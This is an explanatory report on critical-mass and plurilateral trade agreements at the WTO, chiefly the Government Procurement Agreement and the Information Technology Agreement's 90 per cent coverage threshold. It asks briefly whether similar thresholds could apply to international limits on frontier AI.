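# Critical-mass trade agreements and whether their coverage thresholds could suit limits on AI

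## How world trade rules allow agreements among only some countries

A critical-mass agreement is a trade deal among some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that takes effect once the participants account for a large enough share of world trade in the products concerned. Members that do not join also receive its benefits. Governments have used these agreements since the 1990s, mostly to remove tariffs. The agreements take this form because WTO law requires every member's consent to new rules for all, and normally requires an advantage given to one member to be given to every other member.

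### Consensus

Governments use the WTO to negotiate trade rules, monitor each other's trade policies and settle disputes. It opened on 1 January 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose updated version still governs trade in goods. The WTO has 166 members, which account for 98 per cent of world trade (Grieger, 2024, *The WTO's negotiating function*). The members make the decisions, and the secretariat only supports them. They decide at a Ministerial Conference, held at least every two years, and between conferences in a General Council where every member has a seat.

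WTO members decide by consensus. Under a footnote to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. A member that stays silent or absent therefore does not block a decision, but any member present can block it by formally objecting.

If members cannot reach consensus, Article IX:1 of the treaty provides for a vote, with one vote per member and a simple majority for most decisions. Members have chosen not to use it. Australia now argues that voting is lawful and that members avoid it only out of habit, according to Naidu's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. African, Caribbean and Pacific governments reply that three-quarters of a century of constant practice has established consensus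 as the working rule.

By April 2024, almost thirty years after the WTO was founded, its whole membership had concluded two new agreements: one on customs procedures in 2013 and a partial one on fishing subsidies in 2022. Ministers tried in 2024 to add rules on subsidies that contribute to overfishing, which the 2022 agreement had left out. Grieger writes that India alone blocked the text, on the ground that it did not address India's core interests. On 30 November 2026, the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

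The consensus rule is probably not the only reason members fail to take decisions. Adlung and Mamdouh (2017) point out in *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* that most of these decisions are about accepting new treaty obligations, which a sovereign state has to consent to whatever the voting rule. They conclude that governments that want new obligations should go ahead without the rest.

### Most-favoured-nation treatment and schedules

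A group of countries that makes a trade agreement without the others faces most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, the rule that a trade advantage given to one country must go to all WTO members. Bahamas Trade Info's *Let's Talk Most Favoured Nation* (2019) explains that the term means non-discrimination, although it suggests special treatment.

Suppose Norland, an imaginary WTO member, charges a tariff of 8 per cent on imported bicycles. Each member has a schedule, its own binding list of tariff ceilings or services commitments, and Norland's schedule sets the ceiling for bicycles at 10 per cent. Norland may therefore raise its tariff by up to two percentage points. If Norland and its neighbour Sudland, also a member, agree to abolish their bicycle tariffs, Norland must admit bicycles from the other 164 members duty-free as well. If Norland also writes the zero rate into its schedule, a later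 government cannot simply restore the 8 per cent tariff.

Westmark, one of those 164 members, makes many bicycles and keeps its own tariff at 15 per cent. Its factories can now sell duty-free in Norland and Sudland, although Westmark has made no concession in return.

The most commonly used exception to MFN treatment is for regional trade agreements, whose members may favour one another if they free substantially all the trade between them. Norland and Sudland could not meet that condition by freeing trade in bicycles alone.

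### Open and closed agreements

An agreement among some but not all WTO members is called plurilateral. An open plurilateral agreement gives its benefits to all WTO members, and a closed one gives them only to its participants. Some papers, including the Global Solutions Initiative's *Boosting G20 cooperation for WTO reform*, use "inclusive" and "exclusive" instead. The bicycle deal is open, and Westmark is free riding on it by enjoying the benefits of other states' commitments without making any.

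Closed agreements do not have this problem. If Norland and Sudland could lawfully keep the zero rate to themselves, Westmark's exporters would keep paying 8 per cent until Westmark joined. That would give Westmark a reason to join, and the participants would not need to care how many countries stayed out.

Participants in an open agreement care a good deal about which countries stay out, and they care more when those countries have a larger share of the market. If Westmark makes one in fifty of the world's bicycles, its absence matters little to Norland and Sudland. If it makes half of them, Norland's manufacturers face a large new competitor at home without gaining better access to Westmark's market, and Norland has given away a tariff cut it might have traded for that access. Negotiators therefore look for critical mass, which means enough participation, usually measured as a share of trade,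 for participants to accept that outsiders benefit without giving anything. Adlung and Mamdouh put the usual threshold at about 80 or 90 per cent of the world market, and consider that a high bar.

The Global Solutions Initiative brief suggests that open agreements may not need a critical mass of members when they cover regulatory reforms that mostly benefit the country making them. When governments promise to simplify their own licensing procedures, for example, each gets most of the gain from its own reform, so they have little to bargain over.

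Negotiators can make critical mass a legal condition by setting a coverage threshold, so that an agreement takes effect only when its participants hold a stated share of something, such as world trade in a product. The best-known example is the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which removed tariffs on computers and related goods. It could take effect only once its participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in those goods.

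A headcount threshold, by contrast, is met when a stated number of states accept the agreement, whatever their size. Many amendments to WTO rules work this way. They take effect for the members that accept them once two thirds of all members have done so. Westmark's acceptance counts the same as that of a country that makes no bicycles.

### Three ways to give a partial agreement legal effect

An agreement among only some countries does not automatically become WTO law. The participants can give it legal effect in three ways, and outsiders' power to stop them varies greatly among the three.

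The simplest way is for each participant to change its own schedule. If Norland and Sudland replace their bicycle tariff ceilings with zero, the new ceilings become ordinary WTO commitments that they owe to every member. Governments did this for medicines in the mid-1990s and for information technology soon after. For services, they used protocols, which are short legal instruments with the new schedules attached. Each protocol set a deadline for acceptance and the conditions for entry into force. The telecommunications protocol could take effect only if all 69 participating governments accepted it, and it took effect in February 1998. Some of the 70 signatories to the financial services protocol missed the deadline, and the fifty-odd that had met it put the protocol into effect without them in March 1999.

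Any participant can hold up such a deal by refusing to change its own schedule. Members outside the deal have much less power to block it. They have no vote on the deal itself. They can object when a changed schedule goes through certification, but an objector would be holding up a benefit to its own exporters. The whole membership did adopt the services protocols by consensus, but Adlung and Mamdouh maintain that it did so for political reasons and that the law did not require it.

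Schedules can hold only certain kinds of commitments. They don't work for a closed agreement, because MFN treatment extends every commitment in them to all WTO members. A goods schedule mainly covers tariffs. A services schedule can cover more. In the telecommunications deal, 57 of the 69 governments used theirs to commit to a set of regulatory principles, including a regulator independent of the telephone companies. But a services schedule can't hold an agreement on how officials should handle foreign investment in every sector, since that would cover farms and mines as well as services.

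Participants whose agreement is closed, or does not fit elsewhere in WTO rules, can ask to have it added to Annex 4, the part of the WTO's founding treaty that holds closed plurilateral agreements. Under Article II:3, these agreements create rights and obligations only for the members that have accepted them. Article X:9 allows the Ministerial Conference to add a trade agreement to the annex "exclusively by consensus", which rules out a vote if consensus fails. Any one of the 166 members can therefore block the addition, including a member that does not trade in the product and has no intention of joining. The annex now holds two agreements, on government procurement and on civil aircraft, and both date back to negotiations that ended in 1979.

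The investment facilitation agreement shows how little the number of supporters matters under Article X:9. By October 2026 it had 131 participants, or 79 per cent of the WTO's members. They had proposed adding it to Annex 4 twelve times and failed each time, at least once because India alone objected, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). India argues that deals among only some members violate the character of a system made for all, and that investment is outside the WTO's mandate.

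Other countries share India's unease. Forty of the 64 members of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group take part in the investment agreement, yet the group's paper on WTO reform, also from October 2026, discusses plurilateral agreements only as a source of damage that members should limit. Many developing countries fear that the big trading powers will write the rules and that countries joining later will have to accept them unchanged. *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations*, by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, proposes to address that fear with more openness during the talks, clear terms for joining later and technical help, though none of these would remove the veto.

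The rule is also hard to change. Naidu describes Article X:9 as "doubly locked" because members need consensus to use it and, under Article X:2, acceptance by every member to amend it. Article X:2 protects the consensus rule and the main MFN clauses in the same way. A three-quarters majority can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but not one that undermines the rules on amendment. Argentina and the United States have both proposed admitting agreements to Annex 4 on a test of critical mass. Naidu concludes, and the treaty text supports this, that the governments that now object would have to agree to give up their veto before such a test could be adopted.

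The remaining option is a separate treaty outside the WTO. States may make one on any subject, and no outsider can block it. But the treaty creates no WTO rights or obligations, and participants cannot bring disputes about it to the WTO's dispute procedure unless WTO members agree by consensus to extend the procedure to it.

Their existing WTO obligations also stay in force. Norland and Sudland could not exclude Westmark from the zero tariff by moving it into a treaty of their own, because WTO rules cover tariffs and MFN treatment would still apply. Adlung and Mamdouh note that the MFN requirement does not apply to subjects outside WTO rules, so participants can choose whether to share the benefits of an agreement on those subjects with other countries.

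Outsiders regain some leverage if the participants want the WTO to administer the treaty. In October 2026 the United States criticised the Director-General for agreeing to act as depositary, the keeper of the formal acceptances, for a 67-member electronic commerce agreement that had also failed to get into Annex 4. The European Union defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

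A state considering limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, worries much as Norland does that it would hold back while others carried on. Most of the capability is in the United States and China. Governments have made tariff agreements take effect only once the participants account for a stated share of trade. The question is whether states could likewise make limits on AI take effect only once the participants hold a stated share of frontier AI.

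## 1979–2026: Government procurement, where only participants benefit

Government procurement is the purchase of goods, services and construction work by public bodies. The main international agreement on it, the Government Procurement Agreement (GPA), gives only firms from participating countries the right to compete for certain public contracts in the other participating countries. Lists of critical-mass agreements often include the GPA because it too includes only some WTO members, but it has no coverage threshold.

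### The codes of 1979

The GPA goes back to the Tokyo Round of GATT negotiations, which ended in 1979. Earlier rounds had dealt mostly with tariffs, but in this one some governments also wanted rules on other trade barriers. They wrote these rules into separate agreements, known as codes, that bound only their signatories. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* (Hoekman, Winters and Ayele, 2021) lists six codes on such barriers: anti-dumping duties, subsidies, product standards, customs valuation, import licensing and government procurement. Three more covered civil aircraft, dairy products and beef.

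The procurement code took effect on 1 January 1981. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Government Procurement* lists Canada, the European Community, Japan, Singapore and Sweden among the first participants, and Israel joined in 1983. The code covered only goods bought by central government bodies.

The next round, the Uruguay Round, created the WTO. Its negotiators put nearly everything into one package, the single undertaking, which governments had to accept whole to join. The package included five of the six codes on trade barriers, so these became binding on every member. The procurement code and the three product codes stayed optional and went into Annex 4. Members ended the dairy and beef agreements soon afterwards, leaving the two that remain today.

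Few governments cared much about the rules on aircraft, dairy or beef, but procurement concerns every government. Hoekman and colleagues explain that many refused to join the procurement agreement because they wanted to keep using their purchases as industrial policy. For example, a health ministry that buys from a young local manufacturer, even at a higher price, gives that firm income and a track record.

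Members later tried to negotiate much narrower rules, covering only transparency in procurement. Many developing countries rejected the idea at the Cancún ministerial meeting in 2003. They feared that agreeing to publish how they bought things would lead to pressure to buy from foreigners.

The procurement code already existed when the WTO's founders wrote the treaty, so they included it in Annex 4 more or less by default. It did not need a separate consensus, the requirement that has kept the investment agreement out. Hoekman and colleagues leave open whether non-participants would have allowed its creation in 1994 if the code had not already existed.

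### Why governments may discriminate when they buy

Two GATT rules, MFN treatment and national treatment, normally stop a government from favouring some countries' goods. National treatment requires a government to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once they have crossed the border. Article III:8 makes an exception for goods that public bodies buy for their own use. The exception also applies to MFN treatment, because the MFN clause relies on Article III to define which domestic rules it covers. The WTO's services treaty has a similar exemption.

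Government purchases are largely exempt from normal WTO rules, but MFN treatment still governs the tariff on a foreign product that a ministry imports. If Norland has abolished its bicycle tariff, for example, bicycles from Westmark enter duty-free whoever buys them, but Norland's police may refuse to buy them because they come from Westmark. WTO Plurilaterals' web guide *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* slightly overstates the exemption by describing it as complete.

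A group of countries can therefore open their public contracts only to one another. They would not need Annex 4 for that, but the annex gives them access to the WTO's dispute procedure and a committee to run the agreement.

### What each participant opens

Each party to the GPA opens only the government purchases covered by its own lists. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Government Procurement Agreement* sets out what the lists cover: central, regional and local government bodies; other bodies, such as public utilities; services; and construction. If a party has not listed a body, foreign firms have no right to compete for that body's contracts.

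A contract must also reach a minimum value. For 2026 and 2027, according to PolicyRisk, the United States applies the GPA to goods and services contracts worth at least $174,000 for central government bodies, $474,000 for regional and local bodies, and $535,000 for other listed bodies. For construction, the minimum is $6,683,000. The agreement forbids officials from splitting an order to get under the minimum.

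When a contract meets these conditions, the buyer must announce it, give foreign firms enough time to bid, and judge the bids by criteria it has published. A firm that thinks the buyer has broken the rules can challenge the decision in the buyer's country.

The lists also contain exceptions for particular countries, so a party that has opened its cities' contracts can exclude firms from a party that has not opened its own.

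Suppose Norland and Sudland are both parties, and Norland uses the same minimum values as the United States. A third party, Estmark, has opened only its central government's contracts. In response, Norland has added a note to its lists withholding city contracts from Estmark's firms until Estmark opens its own cities' contracts. Westmark has not joined. Norland's capital city now wants to buy 500 electric bicycles for its police at $1,200 each.

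The order comes to $600,000, well above the minimum for a city. A manufacturer from Sudland has a right to bid, and the city must treat its bid like a local one. Estmark also belongs to the agreement, but its manufacturers have no right to bid on this order. They could compete if Norland's interior ministry placed the same order. If the city wanted only 300 bicycles, for $360,000, the order would fall below the minimum and the city could keep the contract for local firms.

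| Buyer and order | Firm from Sudland | Firm from Estmark | Firm from Westmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, $600,000 | Right to bid | No right | No right |
| Ministry, $600,000 | Right to bid | Right to bid | No right |
| City, $360,000 | No right | No right | No right |

Norland may still let the other firms bid, because the agreement leaves each party free to decide how to treat firms that have no rights under it. United States law is stricter. For contracts under the GPA, it generally forbids federal agencies to buy products from countries without a procurement agreement, with an exception for the least developed countries.

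The revised agreement also lets parties respond when one of them narrows its lists. A party that wants to remove a body from its lists must notify the others, and any of them may object. If consultations or arbitration do not settle the matter, the objector can withdraw access to contracts of roughly equal value from that country's firms alone.

### Why the agreement needs no coverage threshold

The GPA is closed, meaning that its parties extend its benefits only to each other, so it can start with whichever countries are willing. An agreement between only two countries would offer little, but each country that joined later would open its own government contracts to the existing parties in return for access to theirs.

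The early versions of the agreement set no minimum level of participation. The 1979 code took effect on a fixed date for the governments that had accepted it. So did the version that ministers signed in Marrakesh in April 1994, which extended the rules to services, construction, regional governments and utilities from 1 January 1996.

In March 2012 the parties adopted a revised text that covered more contracts and, for the first time in a WTO agreement, included explicit rules against corruption. This time, the text could take effect only once enough parties had accepted it. It did so on 6 April 2014, after two thirds had accepted, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government page for exporters. For each remaining party, it took effect 30 days after that party accepted it. Switzerland was the last, in 2021.

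The threshold was based on the number of parties, so the European Union and Liechtenstein each counted as one, although their public purchases differ enormously in size. Early accepters had little need for a threshold based on the value of contracts, because a party that delayed could not claim the new contracts, and the 1994 text still governed its dealings with those that had accepted.

### Joining

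Outsiders join to gain the right to bid for government contracts, and the reward is large in theory. According to an undated WTO brochure, parties have opened procurement worth $1.7 trillion a year to one another.

Any WTO member may apply, but it enters "on terms agreed by that government and the current signatories". The WTO's Director-General receives the application and passes it to the committee that runs the agreement. The applicant then offers a list of the bodies and contracts it would open, and the WTO arranges separate consultations with each existing party, which can ask for more. Because the committee decides by consensus, each party can also hold up the result.

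Costa Rica shows that even a willing applicant can wait more than two years. Marcasur's *Costa Rica's Accession to Government Procurement Agreement* says the country applied in September 2023 and made its first offer in March 2024. In May and June 2025 it submitted revised versions of what was meant to be its final offer. It had still not joined at the end of the year because one party had unresolved concerns, according to *WTO procurement agreement modest developments in 2025* on Djaghe, a procurement site by former US negotiator Jean Heilman Grier. Two parties were delaying Albania, which had circulated a "final" offer in January 2025. An Albanian government notice describes six bilateral meetings in three days that October, at which almost every delegation supported the country's swift entry.

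China has been trying to join the GPA for much longer. When it joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to start talks as soon as possible, and it applied at the end of 2007. By 2019 it had made seven offers. The parties have pressed it to include more regional governments and more state-owned enterprises, which do much of the public buying in China. World Trade Scanner's *Costa Rica's and Albania's Accessions to the GPA 2012 Edge Closer to Conclusion* still lists China among the continuing negotiations, along with Kazakhstan, the Kyrgyz Republic and Tajikistan.

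Djaghe notes that in 2025 the European Union excluded Chinese medical devices from larger public contracts on the ground that China refused European manufacturers reciprocal access. The EU could do so because China has no rights under the GPA. This pressure has not led China to join so far. According to Grier (2026), China has since adopted standards that define which products count as domestic under its own procurement law, which a government needs if it wants to favor domestic products.

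China's case is probably a poor guide to how exclusion affects small countries. A country with a small public sector gives up little by joining and gains access to much bigger markets. China would be opening one of the world's largest procurement markets, so the parties ask a great deal of it and it has more to lose by agreeing. Using exclusive benefits to draw China into an AI agreement would be difficult for similar reasons.

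### Slow growth

Grier's February 2026 review found that the GPA had added no party since North Macedonia joined in 2023. It had 22 parties covering 49 WTO members, about 30 per cent of the membership. The EU and its member states make up more than half of the 49, and many of those states joined the GPA by joining the EU, without negotiating separately on procurement.

Hoekman and colleagues argue that the GPA has grown so little mainly because it is an exchange of market access, which is also what makes it worth closing to outsiders. Many developing countries have few firms that could win contracts abroad, so they would have to open their own government purchases to foreign firms and would gain little in return. Their governments would also lose a tool of industrial policy.

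Another loss, which the parties may not have intended, is that fair tendering practices have spread slowly. Half of the GPA covers these practices, such as announcing contracts, publishing criteria and hearing complaints. A country would benefit from most of them even if no foreign firm ever bid. Hoekman and colleagues attribute the slow spread to tying them to market access. A government can copy the rules without joining, but then no other country can hold it to them.

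The incentive to join weakens further when parties let outsiders bid. The White House complained about this in April 2025, in the summary of a trade policy report that Djaghe examined. It said that because some parties open their contracts to firms from countries that have promised nothing, American suppliers have to compete for access that the agreement was supposed to reserve for them. The complaint seems fair on this point, because if Norland's city buys from Westmark whenever Westmark is cheapest, Westmark has little reason to open its own contracts.

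Some governments have begun to exclude outsiders more strictly. The Government of Canada's *Canada's new government implements interim reciprocal procurement to protect Canadian businesses* (2025) announced that suppliers from countries that are not trading partners would lose access to new non-defence federal contracts above $10,000, unless an exception applied. It is too early to tell whether such policies will bring in new members.

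### Whether parties buy more from abroad

Foreign firms can have the right to bid and still lose. Officials can write a specification that suits a local firm, or find the local bid more convincing, and a foreign bidder will struggle to prove discrimination.

Research gives little sign that the GPA has had a large effect on how much governments buy from abroad. Anirudh Shingal's *Services Procurement under the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement* (2011) used figures that Japan and Switzerland had reported to the WTO, and found that the share of services contracts going to foreign suppliers had fallen over time in both countries. Stephanie Rickard and Daniel Kono's *Think Globally, Buy Locally* (2014) compared government purchasing and imports across many countries, and found no evidence that the GPA or the procurement chapters of regional trade agreements had made governments buy more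 from abroad.

The amounts governments buy directly from abroad are also small. In a 2019 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the federal government awarded about $12 billion in contracts to firms located abroad in 2015. About $5 billion of that went to firms in six major trading partners, whose central governments bought about $2 billion from the United States. These figures understate how much governments buy from abroad because they leave out purchases from foreign companies' local subsidiaries and foreign goods sold by domestic dealers.

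None of this measures what would have happened without the agreement. Hoekman and colleagues point out that countries may join voluntary trade agreements because they already expect to gain from more trade. That would normally make an agreement look more effective than it is, which makes the lack of a visible effect here harder to explain away. However, a fall in the foreign share could also mean that foreign suppliers had set up local branches.

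### If the United States left

The United States nearly withdrew from the GPA in 2020. The April 2025 report, which described access as "lopsided" and cited the 2019 audit, recommended that the country renegotiate the agreement and leave if that failed.

No coverage threshold prevents a party from leaving. It can do so on 60 days' notice, and the agreement continues among the others, however large the departing party. But a country that leaves loses its rights in the others' markets. Miller & Chevalier's *What Then?*, a law firm's analysis of the earlier plan, focused on contractors from nearly 50 countries who might be at a disadvantage in Washington. American firms would also lose. According to Djaghe, their rights to Canadian public contracts come only from the GPA, because Canada accepted no procurement obligations in its regional trade agreement with the United States and Mexico.

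The United States has also sought access through separate deals with countries outside the GPA. In March 2026 Ecuador agreed to let American companies bid for its defence ministry's contracts and to hold open tenders for energy projects (Grier 2026, *US reciprocal trade framework agreements procurement*). None of the agreements Grier reviewed, including Ecuador's, had taken effect by 10 April.

The latest dispute is between two parties, the United States and Canada. On 16 September 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum against Canadian goods, The White House's *Restoring Reciprocity in Government Procurement* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Trump signs order to remove Canadian goods from federal procurement* (2026) described it as an instruction to remove all Canadian products from federal purchasing. IANS's fuller account, *Trump targets Canadian goods in US contracts amid trade deal row*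 (2026), describes a narrower instruction to identify Canadian goods in civilian procurement and pursue their removal where the law permits.

The memorandum accuses Canada of favouring its own products while Canadian firms keep their access to US federal procurement worth more than $280 billion a year. That sum is the whole market the United States has opened under the GPA, and Canadian firms win only part of it. The memorandum does not withdraw the United States from the agreement. If officials remove Canadian goods from contracts that the GPA opens to Canada, Canada could bring a dispute at the WTO or try to negotiate. The memorandum allows for negotiation, since Washington could readmit the goods if Canada changed its policy.

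## 1996–1997: The Information Technology Agreement and its 90 per cent condition

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) removed tariffs on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and related goods. In the mid-1990s countries traded about $600 billion of these goods a year, roughly a tenth of world merchandise trade. Unlike the procurement agreement, the ITA is open. Participants met its 90 per cent condition in March 1997.

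### The road to Singapore

The US Trade Expansion Act of 1962 had contained a similar test. It allowed the president to cut tariffs by up to half in trade negotiations, and to go further for a category of goods only if the United States and the European Community together accounted for 80 per cent of world exports of those goods. The WTO's *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012), an official history, traces the idea of critical mass to this "dominant supplier" rule. If the two negotiating parties made four fifths of the exports, other countries could gain little from the deal without offering concessions in return.

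During the Uruguay Round, the United States proposed removing tariffs on electronics. The European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then known in Geneva, refused, partly because some European chip makers opposed the idea. The EC also had relatively high tariffs on some of these goods, so it wanted Japan and the United States to offer it more in other areas. After the round, its semiconductor tariffs still averaged 10 per cent, and those on some chips stayed at 14 per cent.

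American computer makers tried again in 1995, when their association, the Information Technology Industry Council, proposed an agreement to remove tariffs on computer hardware, chips and software by 2000. Associations in Europe, Japan and Canada joined the campaign. The Clinton administration hesitated because it did not want to antagonise the EC so soon after the refusal, but it took up the proposal that April. The EC and Japan replied that they had enough to deal with from the Uruguay Round.

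They changed their minds within months. Trade in these goods was growing faster than trade in most others, and governments had begun to see cheap computers as a way to make the rest of the economy more productive. Removing a tariff on computers helps every domestic firm that uses them, so a country can more easily accept that some foreign sellers will benefit without giving anything in return. In December 1995 the EC and the United States endorsed the idea at a summit in Madrid.

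From February 1996 the United States, the EC, Japan and Canada, a group known as the Quad, negotiated in Geneva. They planned to agree among themselves and then bring in others. In April the EC set three conditions: joining a semiconductor arrangement between the United States and Japan, negotiating on non-tariff barriers, and receiving compensation in other sectors. The talks broke down and resumed only after the United States had settled the semiconductor question with Japan in August and, informally, with the EC in September. EU governments formally opened their side of the negotiations on 16 November, less than four weeks before the Singapore conference, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the elimination of duties on information technology products* (1997).

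The Quad also had to agree on a list of goods before anyone could calculate a share of trade. The United States wanted to leave out fibre-optic cables and photocopiers, and the EC wanted to leave out televisions, CD players and other consumer electronics. Customs officials also disagreed about how to classify some new products, such as multimedia computers that could play music and receive television. In October the EC suggested dividing the list in two. One part would identify goods by their international customs codes, and the other would describe the disputed products in words and cover them however customs officials classified them. The Quad accepted this and left consumer electronics off the list, which disappointed several Asian exporters.

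Because the tariff cuts would go to every WTO member, the Quad needed the other large manufacturers to join. The EC named twelve governments that it wanted to include: Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Taiwan and Thailand. Eight of them had joined by the following March. Raghavan (1997), in *ITP Pact Nets Less Than 90% 'Threshold'*, reported that the insistence on the threshold came mainly from the EC. This may be because the EC's tariffs on chips gave it more protection to give up than the United States or Japan, and so more to lose from free riding.

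Many Asian governments waited to see whether the United States and the European Union could agree. In July 1996 the trade ministers of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, promised only to consider the proposal. President Clinton and Japan's prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, then intervened personally, and on 25 November APEC's leaders called for an agreement at Singapore.

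The United States and the EC reached a preliminary deal on 11 December, during the conference. Some EU governments still wanted compensation for opening their chip markets, and the United States agreed to remove tariffs on vodka, gin, rum and other white spirits. "We're not trying to pretend that whisky and cognac are IT products," said a European spokesman quoted in *A 'Critical Mass' Approach to Negotiations in the WTO* (Adeyemi, 2021).

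The spirits deal was also open to all, and it hurt some outsiders. Caribbean rum producers had special access to the American and European markets. Raghavan (1997), in *IT Accord Now Covers 38 Nations*, pointed out that they would lose this advantage once every country's rum entered duty-free.

### Paragraph 4

Ministers adopted the ITA on 13 December 1996. They recorded in the preamble to the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) that they already represented "well over 80 per cent" of world trade in the goods. Their condition for going ahead is in paragraph 4 of the annex and has several parts.

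Participants representing "approximately 90 per cent of world trade" had to notify the WTO's Director-General in writing that they accepted the agreement. The word "approximately" allowed them to treat 89 per cent as enough, but they set no exact margin and did not specify whether trade meant exports, imports or both. Raghavan counted both when he gave Malaysia's share. This makes sense because a large exporter that stays out can still sell duty-free to the participants, while a large importer that stays out can keep charging tariffs on their exports.

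A footnote required the WTO Secretariat to calculate the participants' share of trade using the most recent data available at the time of the meeting. Participants therefore could not choose the statistics that suited them or count trade they only expected.

Participants had to meet by 1 April 1997 to review the acceptances. A government that wanted to count as a participant had to circulate a draft of its new tariff commitments by 1 March. Governments could still accept the agreement later, but their acceptance might come too late to count towards the threshold. The annex has no provision for missing the target, so the participants would have had to negotiate an extension or give up.

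If the participants' share of world trade in the goods fell "somewhat short" of 90 per cent, they could also consider how far their main trading partners in those goods were taking part. Suppose the share was 86 per cent, and a participant called Norland did 97 per cent of its computer trade with other participants. Norland would have little to fear from outsiders and could agree to start. Another participant, Sudland, might have its strongest competitor among the outsiders and could reasonably want to wait. The text sets no lower limit for "somewhat short". Raghavan thought the wording would give the major traders some room to proceed.

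The participants were to determine at the meeting whether they had met the criteria. The Secretariat supplied the percentage but had no power to start or stop the agreement. Letting the participants decide was sensible for an open tariff deal, because the threshold protected them against free riding and they would lose if they set it too low. Outsiders stood to gain from the tariff cuts at any level of participation.

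Besides meeting the 90 per cent threshold, participants had to be satisfied with one another's timetables for cutting tariffs and approve one another's schedules by consensus. A single participant could therefore have delayed the agreement even if participants accounted for 95 per cent of world trade.

The participants would apply the test only once. The annex has no provision for restoring the tariffs if a large participant later left or trade shifted towards countries outside the agreement.

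### From 83 to 92.5 per cent

The March 1997 issue of the WTO's newsletter, headed *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed*, counts 29 participants at Singapore with about 83 per cent of world trade. Other accounts give 28 or 14 for the same group. The counts differ because the EC signed once for its 15 members and Switzerland also signed for Liechtenstein.

Most of the missing seven percentage points were in Asia. By the end of January, after two weeks of technical talks, New Zealand and Costa Rica had agreed to join, but the total was still below 90 per cent. Malaysia accounted for nearly 5.5 per cent. Its factories imported chips, processed them further and re-exported them, so they stood to gain from lower tariffs on both their materials and their products. The government was also planning a technology district near its new capital and hoped to attract American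 firms. Raghavan expected Malaysia to join because staying out might discourage those firms.

Several governments tried to add goods to the list before committing themselves. Malaysia asked for cameras and video monitors, Norway for radar and navigation equipment, and Australia for copper wire and optical fibre. The Quad refused, fearing that any addition would upset the bargain it had struck at Singapore, and instead offered to review the list from October 1997.

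The Quad was more flexible about timing. Developing countries won most of their requests to phase out certain tariffs more slowly, although India, Malaysia and Thailand failed to get some deadlines moved beyond 2005. Adeyemi presents these longer timetables as the concession that brought in the Asian countries needed to meet the threshold. That seems right, though Malaysia's interest in cheap components probably also mattered.

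The total passed the 90 per cent threshold over the first weekend of March. Raghavan's second report put it at a little over 92 per cent, with ten new countries since Singapore. His list included the Philippines, which turned out not to be ready in time.

On 24 March the EU's Council of Ministers formally noted that participants representing approximately 90 per cent had accepted. In the same decision, it told its president to notify the EC's acceptance. Without the EC the total could not have come close to 90 per cent, so the ministers seem to have been relying on acceptances that had not yet arrived.

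The participants met in Geneva on 25 and 26 March. Twenty-one notifications had arrived beforehand, and four more came in on the second day. The newcomers since Singapore were Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, India, Israel, Macau, Malaysia, New Zealand, Romania, Slovakia and Thailand. The Secretariat calculated that the 40 participating governments accounted for 92.5 per cent of world trade in the goods, and they agreed to start.

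Costa Rica was the only Latin American country among them. Brazil had shown no willingness to join, and Argentina would reportedly have joined only with its partners in Mercosur, the South American customs union. These countries would get the tariff cuts anyway, but, as Raghavan observed, they gave up their say in which goods the participants would add later.

### Which participants were pivotal

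The agreement's coverage exceeded 90 per cent by 2.5 percentage points. If participants had insisted on a full 90 per cent, any government with a share larger than 2.5 per cent would have been a pivotal state, meaning that they could not have met the threshold without it.

The newsletter's table of the ten largest exporters and ten largest importers in 1995 allows a rough estimate of who these were. Malaysia exported $32.84 billion of office and telecommunications equipment and imported $22.22 billion, for a total of $55.06 billion. That is 6.5 per cent of the $844.08 billion of exports and imports in the table. Malaysia's share of world trade in this equipment was lower, because the table leaves out smaller traders.

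A lower estimate of Malaysia's share uses the WTO's figure of about $600 billion for world trade in goods covered by the ITA. Each country's exports are another's imports, so counting both gives $1,200 billion, of which Malaysia's trade is 4.6 per cent. This is probably too low, because the $600 billion likely includes trade between EU countries, which the table excludes. Raghavan reported 5.5 per cent, which is between the two estimates.

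Without Malaysia, the participants would therefore have accounted for between 86 and 88 per cent of world trade. The same calculation for the other large participants gives the following estimates.

| Participant | Exports plus imports, 1995 | Estimated share of world trade | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $237.9 billion | 20–28% | 64–73% |
| European Communities | $161.9 billion | 13–19% | 73–79% |
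| Japan | $144.3 billion | 12–17% | 75–80% |
| Singapore | $66.0 billion | 5–8% | 85–87% |
| Malaysia | $55.1 billion | 5–7% | 86–88% |
| Korea | $49.7 billion | 4–6% | 87–88% |
| Taiwan | $45.2 billion | 4–5% | 87–89% |
| Canada | $31.4 billion | 3–4% | 89–90% |

These shares are estimates, and the products they cover do not exactly match the ITA's list. That list includes scientific instruments and chip-making machines, for example, and excludes consumer electronics. A country's share of the goods on the ITA's list could be one or two percentage points higher or lower.

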